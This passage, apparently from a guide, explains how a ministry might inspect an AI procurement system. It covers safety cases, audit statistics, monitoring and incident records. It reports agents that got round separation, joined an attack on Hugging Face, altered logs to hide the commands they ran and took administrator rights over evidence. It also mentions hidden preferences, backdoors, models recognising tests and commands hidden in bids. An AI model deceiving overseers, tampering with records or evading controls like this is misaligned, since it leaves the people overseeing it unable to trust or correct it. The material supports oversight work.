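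Yampolskiy also appeals to computational irreducibility, the idea that the outcome of some processes can only be found by running every step. Even if a large AI system is such a process, many of its properties may be easy to establish. For example, anyone can prove that a chess game between two strong programs will never have three white kings on the board, even though nobody can predict its millionth position without playing it out. An inspector can also run every step on a copy of the system in a simulation, although the copy will encounter different events from the original.

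The proof that a developer can plant undetectable backdoors is the most rigorous of his premises, but it doesn't show that every model has one, or that a backdoor could get a payment past separate software. His comparison with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which no one can know both a particle's position and its velocity exactly, is only an analogy. He infers that people can assess a system's state only if they stop it from learning, but this is easy because an inspector can study a frozen copy while the original keeps working.

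Several premises are about where a system ends and what it can experience. A system might use outside databases and other AI systems as parts of its own thinking, or notice opportunities for action that no human would. The inspector can address some of this by listing and logging every connection, as promise (c) requires. Yampolskiy adds that nobody can observe another being's conscious experience. That may matter a great deal for the welfare of AI systems, but an inspector doesn't need to settle the question to find out what a system will do.

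Freivalds' test and interactive proofs let a weak checker catch wrong answers from a far stronger machine, so Yampolskiy's premise that a narrow or slower system can't effectively monitor a more general or faster one is false as a universal rule. But those methods work for exact claims, and he is mainly concerned with unknown abilities, for which there is no exact claim to check. He also writes that a superintelligent system could acquire skills that no human has, and that testing for them would be nearly impossible. An inspector can still test for the effects of a skill, such as money leaving an account, without understanding the skill itself. But the inspector has to know which effects to look for, and the test may come too late if the first effect is irreversible.

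Yampolskiy's conclusion varies in strength. In the abstract he claims only that people can't reliably foresee "some capabilities", but elsewhere he calls accurate prediction of unsafe effects "likely to be impossible". The weaker claim is well supported, and much of the evidence for it is stronger now than when he wrote. His premises don't establish that monitoring is useless, and he himself recommends keeping complete logs, having AI systems monitor one another, and deliberately attacking systems to find their weaknesses. He sees a paradox in using AI systems to monitor one another, because it encourages people to build ever more capable monitoring software, which then needs monitoring itself.

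The argument is strongest against a promise the ministry didn't ask for, that the purchasing system has no dangerous abilities. The three promises it did ask for are narrower. An inspector can count unauthorised actions without predicting everything the system might do, and can compare fingerprints without understanding the system at all. Officials can only partly check the promise about hidden preferences, because they can confirm a biased award once someone points it out, but no AI inspector can prove to them that it has pointed out every one.

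## Reaching a verdict and keeping it up to date

The ministry's inspector now has a count of clean test purchases, the results of several searches for a hidden preference, and fingerprints that match the running system. The ministry must use all this evidence to decide whether to let the system spend public money. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power make such decisions using a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as specific to a particular context, so a safety case for buying office furniture would not cover buying medicines.

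### Building the argument

A safety case starts with a top claim, such as "the system is safe enough to handle the ministry's purchases for the next twelve months". The writer breaks this into sub-claims that, if all true, would make the top claim true. Each sub-claim has its own evidence, and each step from evidence to claim relies on assumptions. The writer then looks for reasons to doubt each step by asking how the evidence could be accurate and the claim still false. More evidence may resolve a doubt. If it doesn't, the writer can narrow the claim until the doubt no longer applies, or record the doubt as unresolved.

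A short version for the ministry might look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Fewer than 1 unauthorised action in 100,000 purchases | 300,000 clean simulated purchases | The automated grader notices every violation | It caught all 60 planted violations, but could still miss 5% of real ones |
| (b) Swapping suppliers' names changes awards by at most 1 percentage point | Repeated swaps and two searches for hidden behaviour | A preference would respond to the name | It might respond to a phrase or a date |
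| (c) The inspected system handles every purchase | Attestation reports that match the inspector's fingerprints | The fingerprints cover everything that affects a purchase | Somebody could alter a database outside the protected zone |

The inspector can address the doubt about the grader with a longer test. If the grader misses 5 per cent of violations, 300,000 clean purchases count as only 285,000, and the 3/n rule gives a limit of 1.05 in 100,000, just above the promised 1 in 100,000. About 316,000 clean purchases would bring the limit back down to the promised rate. More purchases won't settle the doubt about (b), so the inspector has to keep the claim narrow and report the rest of the promise as unchecked. For (c), the inspector can add the database to the list of things to compare.

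*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument that an AI system won't cause a catastrophe. The system may be unable to cause one, outside controls may prevent it, the system may be trustworthy, or credible AI advisers may vouch for it. The same distinction is useful for smaller harms. To accept promises (a) and (b), the ministry has to trust the network. The conventional program that blocks large unsigned payments is a control, and the argument for it is easier to check because it holds whether or not the network is trustworthy.

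### Safety cases at AI companies

Developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to build or release, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends safety cases as one way to do so. OpenAI moved towards this after its agents broke into Hugging Face. On 28 September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of AI ability brings new complexity.

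The guidelines cover only training, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three*. Developers would review training data, track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds that would block a run. Senior managers would examine the safety case, and each could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese report on the guidelines, adds that the managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews.

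By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and from there to customers. The company conducts these reviews itself, so an outside inspector should treat a developer's safety case as a list of claims to test.

The US government has asked for something similar. On 16 October three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test highly capable agents. They recommend a structured risk assessment before each training run, evaluation or deployment. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that work should start or resume only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. The agencies also recommend independent auditors, but the company still decides whether to proceed.

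In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's guidelines would be a great improvement if the company fully carried them out, but doubts that they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worries about their reliance on a list of risks, which can't include a danger nobody has thought of.

### Starting from the conclusion

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has long objected that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that supports this conclusion and may not notice evidence against it.

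In 2006 a British air force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors. Many of the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for more than 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

Defenders of safety cases reply that this was a failure to write one properly, and that a written argument at least gives critics specific claims to challenge. If a safety case states the assumption that an old aircraft must be safe, a reviewer can dispute it. A company can also make criticism part of the process. OpenAI's guidelines call for written dissents and "pre-mortems", in which staff imagine that a run has gone badly and explain how it might have happened.

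These replies are convincing only if the critic has no stake in the answer. OpenAI's dissenters work for the company that wants the run to go ahead. The ministry could pay its second inspection firm a fixed fee to write the strongest case that the system is unfit for use, then read both documents before deciding.

### What several clean results add up to

In the earlier example, a clean search lowered the probability of a hidden preference from 10 per cent to about 4.5 per cent, assuming that the method detects 58 per cent of hidden preferences and never flags a fair system. Out of 1,000 such systems, 100 would have a hidden preference, and the audit would expose 58 of these and miss 42.

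A second, independent audit would expose 58 per cent of the remaining 42 and miss about 18. The suspicion after two clean results is

0.1 × 0.42² / (0.1 × 0.42² + 0.9) ≈ 1.9%

If the second audit has the same blind spots as the first, it misses the same 42 systems, and the suspicion stays at 4.5 per cent. Two firms that use the same AI investigator with the same tools may be close to this case. Most pairs of audits probably share some blind spots but not all. If the second audit caught 29 per cent of what the first had missed, half its usual rate, the suspicion would fall to 3.2 per cent. The inspector can estimate the overlap by trying both methods on models with planted flaws and counting how many of the flaws the first method missed are found by the second.

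False alarms matter even more when an audit finds something. If the method wrongly flags 20 per cent of fair systems, it will flag 180 of the 900 fair ones along with the 58 it correctly flags. Only 24 per cent of the flagged systems would have a hidden preference, so the inspector has to confirm the finding with a reproducible example before calling the promise broken.

The starting figure of 10 per cent is a judgement, and it strongly affects the result. Someone whose suspicion started at 50 per cent would still be at 30 per cent after one clean audit and 15 per cent after two. The inspector should publish the result for several starting figures, so that the developer and its critics can each see how much the evidence should change their own opinion.

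The 58 per cent is the least reliable number in the calculation, because it comes from AuditBench's planted flaws and generous scoring. If the real detection rate were 20 per cent, one clean audit would lower the suspicion only from 10 to 8.2 per cent. The ministry could get a more relevant rate, though still one based on planted flaws, by having the developer train copies of the purchasing system to favour a supplier in various ways and mix them with unaltered copies. The inspector would then examine all of them without knowing which were which.

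Doubts also add up across promises. Suppose the inspector puts the chance that promise (a) is false at 5 per cent, and the chances for (b) and (c) at 2 per cent each. The chance that at least one is false could be as high as 9 per cent, depending on how the three are related. The ministry should decide how much doubt it can accept about all three together before it sees any results.

### Four possible verdicts

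An inspector can find that the evidence confirms a claim, refutes it or leaves it undetermined, or can approve the system under limits. The purchase test for promise (a) can lead to any of the first three verdicts. If the inspector planned 300,000 purchases and saw no failures, the test supports the claim. Seven or more failures would refute it, because a system exactly at the promised limit would fail that often only about 3 per cent of the time. One to six failures leave the claim undetermined, and the report should not describe one failure as almost confirming the claim or six as almost refuting it.

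A claim can stay undetermined because no method exists to test it or because the developer refused access. The report should specify which, since a buyer might accept the first reason but refuse to sign because of the second. For example, nobody can currently rule out a preference triggered by a phrase the inspector doesn't know. But if the developer kept the tender records in its training data secret, it prevented the inspector from checking an obvious source of bias.

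Approval under limits lets the ministry use a system despite unresolved doubts. The ministry could remove suppliers' names before the system compares bids, cap the orders the system may place without a signature, and hold large payments for a day. It should match each limit to a particular doubt in the safety case, since removing names, for example, would not stop the system from favoring one supplier's writing style.

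OpenAI applied similar conditions to its own work in August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather more evidence about the model's behaviour.

### Writing down what nobody checked

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to have the same structure, covering the audit's scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The company should be able to correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Its board, and sometimes regulators, would receive the full report, while the public might get a summary or a redacted version. A summary that left out the verdict's conditions would mislead the ministry, so the verdict and its conditions should appear in the same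 sentence.

The ministry learns very little from "We found no hidden preference" unless the auditors also describe their search and its limits. They could write, "We searched for 160 hours with query tools and internal signals. The same methods found 11 of 20 planted preferences. We could not examine the training data. We would probably have missed a preference triggered by a rare phrase." The ministry could act on each of these details, for example by paying for a longer search, demanding the training data in the next contract, or shortening the approval period.

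### When a finding expires

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust their models and people use them differently. They want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when an important one fails. For the ministry, the list could include these events:

| Event | What lapses |
|---|---|
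| The developer retrains or compresses the model | All tests of (a) and (b) |
| Somebody changes the standing instructions or a filter | The purchase count and the name swaps |
| The ministry connects a new tool | The purchase count, and any claim that the network has no other route to the bank |
| The ministry uses the system for a new kind of purchase | Any finding from tests that left out such purchases |
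| Bidders discover a new trick | The purchase count |
| Researchers publish a better way to find hidden behaviour | The clean searches for (b) |

The last two leave every fingerprint unchanged, so comparing fingerprints won't reveal them. Williams and colleagues found further evidence that a model's behaviour can shift without a new release. For many kinds of misbehaviour they tracked, the rate varied more while one model was in service than between that model and its successor. Some of this variation may come from edits to the standing instructions, which the ministry would detect by comparing fingerprints.

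A strict rule may lead a developer to put off repairs, because each one would mean repeating 300,000 purchases. The contract could instead let the repaired system continue under tighter limits. If it made 20,000 purchases without a failure in the first week, its failure rate would probably be below 15 in 100,000, which might be acceptable for small orders while the full test runs.

Some findings should also expire on a fixed date, in case nobody notices an event that invalidates them. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under EU rules to reconsider the safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It must revise a report sooner if further training changes a model's abilities or a new connection increases the risk. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that periodically assessing a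 whole company is a much more promising way to judge whether AI systems act against their developers' wishes than the usual assessment of one model at its release.

### What monitoring adds

If the system runs unchanged for a year without an unauthorised action, the ministry can add 200,000 real purchases to the 300,000 simulated ones. By the 3/n rule, 500,000 clean purchases put the failure rate below 0.6 in 100,000. This assumes somebody would have noticed a failure. Real purchases are also better evidence than simulated ones, since they involve real bidders and give the system fewer signs that it is being tested.

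Real use can reveal failures that tests don't cover. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that misbehaved in new ways once a limited group inside the company started using it. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring that follows whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. The ministry could also limit use at first, to one department and small orders.

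Detection and notification can be slow. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar article by a security company executive, notes that one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police and nobody noticed for 72 days. In 72 days, the ministry's system would handle about 39,000 purchases. OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach.

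Incident reports from other users can warn the ministry about failures it hasn't yet seen. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* says that any OpenAI employee can flag misbehaviour and ask for it to be published, although technical staff decide. A published report covers what happened, the harm and how the company discovered the incident. OpenAI cautions that such reports don't indicate how often its models misbehave, so an inspector can use them to write new tests but not to estimate a failure rate.

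The contract also has to define an incident. The federal practices cover significant "uninstructed" actions that bypass an operator's controls, and The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the practices treat actions caused by an attacker's hidden instructions as instructed. If a bidder hid a command in a bid and the system paid, the payment would clearly breach promise (a) but fall outside that definition. Mowshowitz would also count prevented attempts as incidents. At the ministry, these would include every unsigned order that the payment program blocked, which would give the inspector far more evidence than the few that got through.

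### Records an investigator needs

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test found a way to exchange messages, although the company had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the evidence behind its findings in unusual detail.

The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. By tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them, the investigators could reconstruct which agents had proposed a plan and which had carried it out.

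The investigators had to check whether the records were complete. OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that could miss agents that had helped in other ways. It later supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board, some of them already in the first set. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. But most transcripts had small gaps, so the records captured only a little over 90 per cent of it.

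The transcripts gave no times for individual actions. The investigators worked these out from other evidence and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. They needed a reliable order of events to tell whether an agent proposed the attack or joined it later.

The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, they had made the log display a different command from the one they ran. These alterations were small experiments and easy to spot. But by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the messages, agents had gained administrator rights over a system that ran the message store. METR thinks it unlikely that they altered the messages in any important way but can't rule it out. METR also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. It can't rule out that the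 model misled the investigators.

OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved, so the investigators couldn't run it to see whether it would do the same again. The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. The investigation therefore explains what the agents did much better than why training produced agents that would do it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a broader kind of inquiry that METR had proposed earlier. Investigators would run every model involved, search the training data for similar behaviour, and perhaps retrain models without parts of the data to see what changed. This could take weeks or months, whereas METR's team had six days on site.

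A commenter on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* posted on the forum LessWrong wants outside investigators to have the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates air crashes. The commenter also wants legislators to consider requiring that access for serious incidents. The ministry can't pass such a law, but its contract can require the developer to keep the records an investigator would need. These include the full reasoning and action log of every purchase, with exact times, and a copy of each approved version's weights, instructions and tools. The federal practices also call for companies to preserve a model's weights and environment as far as an investigation needs them.

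The purchasing system must not be able to edit these records. OpenAI's guidelines suggest storage that accepts new entries but allows no changes to old ones. The payment software should keep a separate log. If the purchasing system records that an official approved an order but the payment software has no signature for it, the investigator knows which log to examine first.
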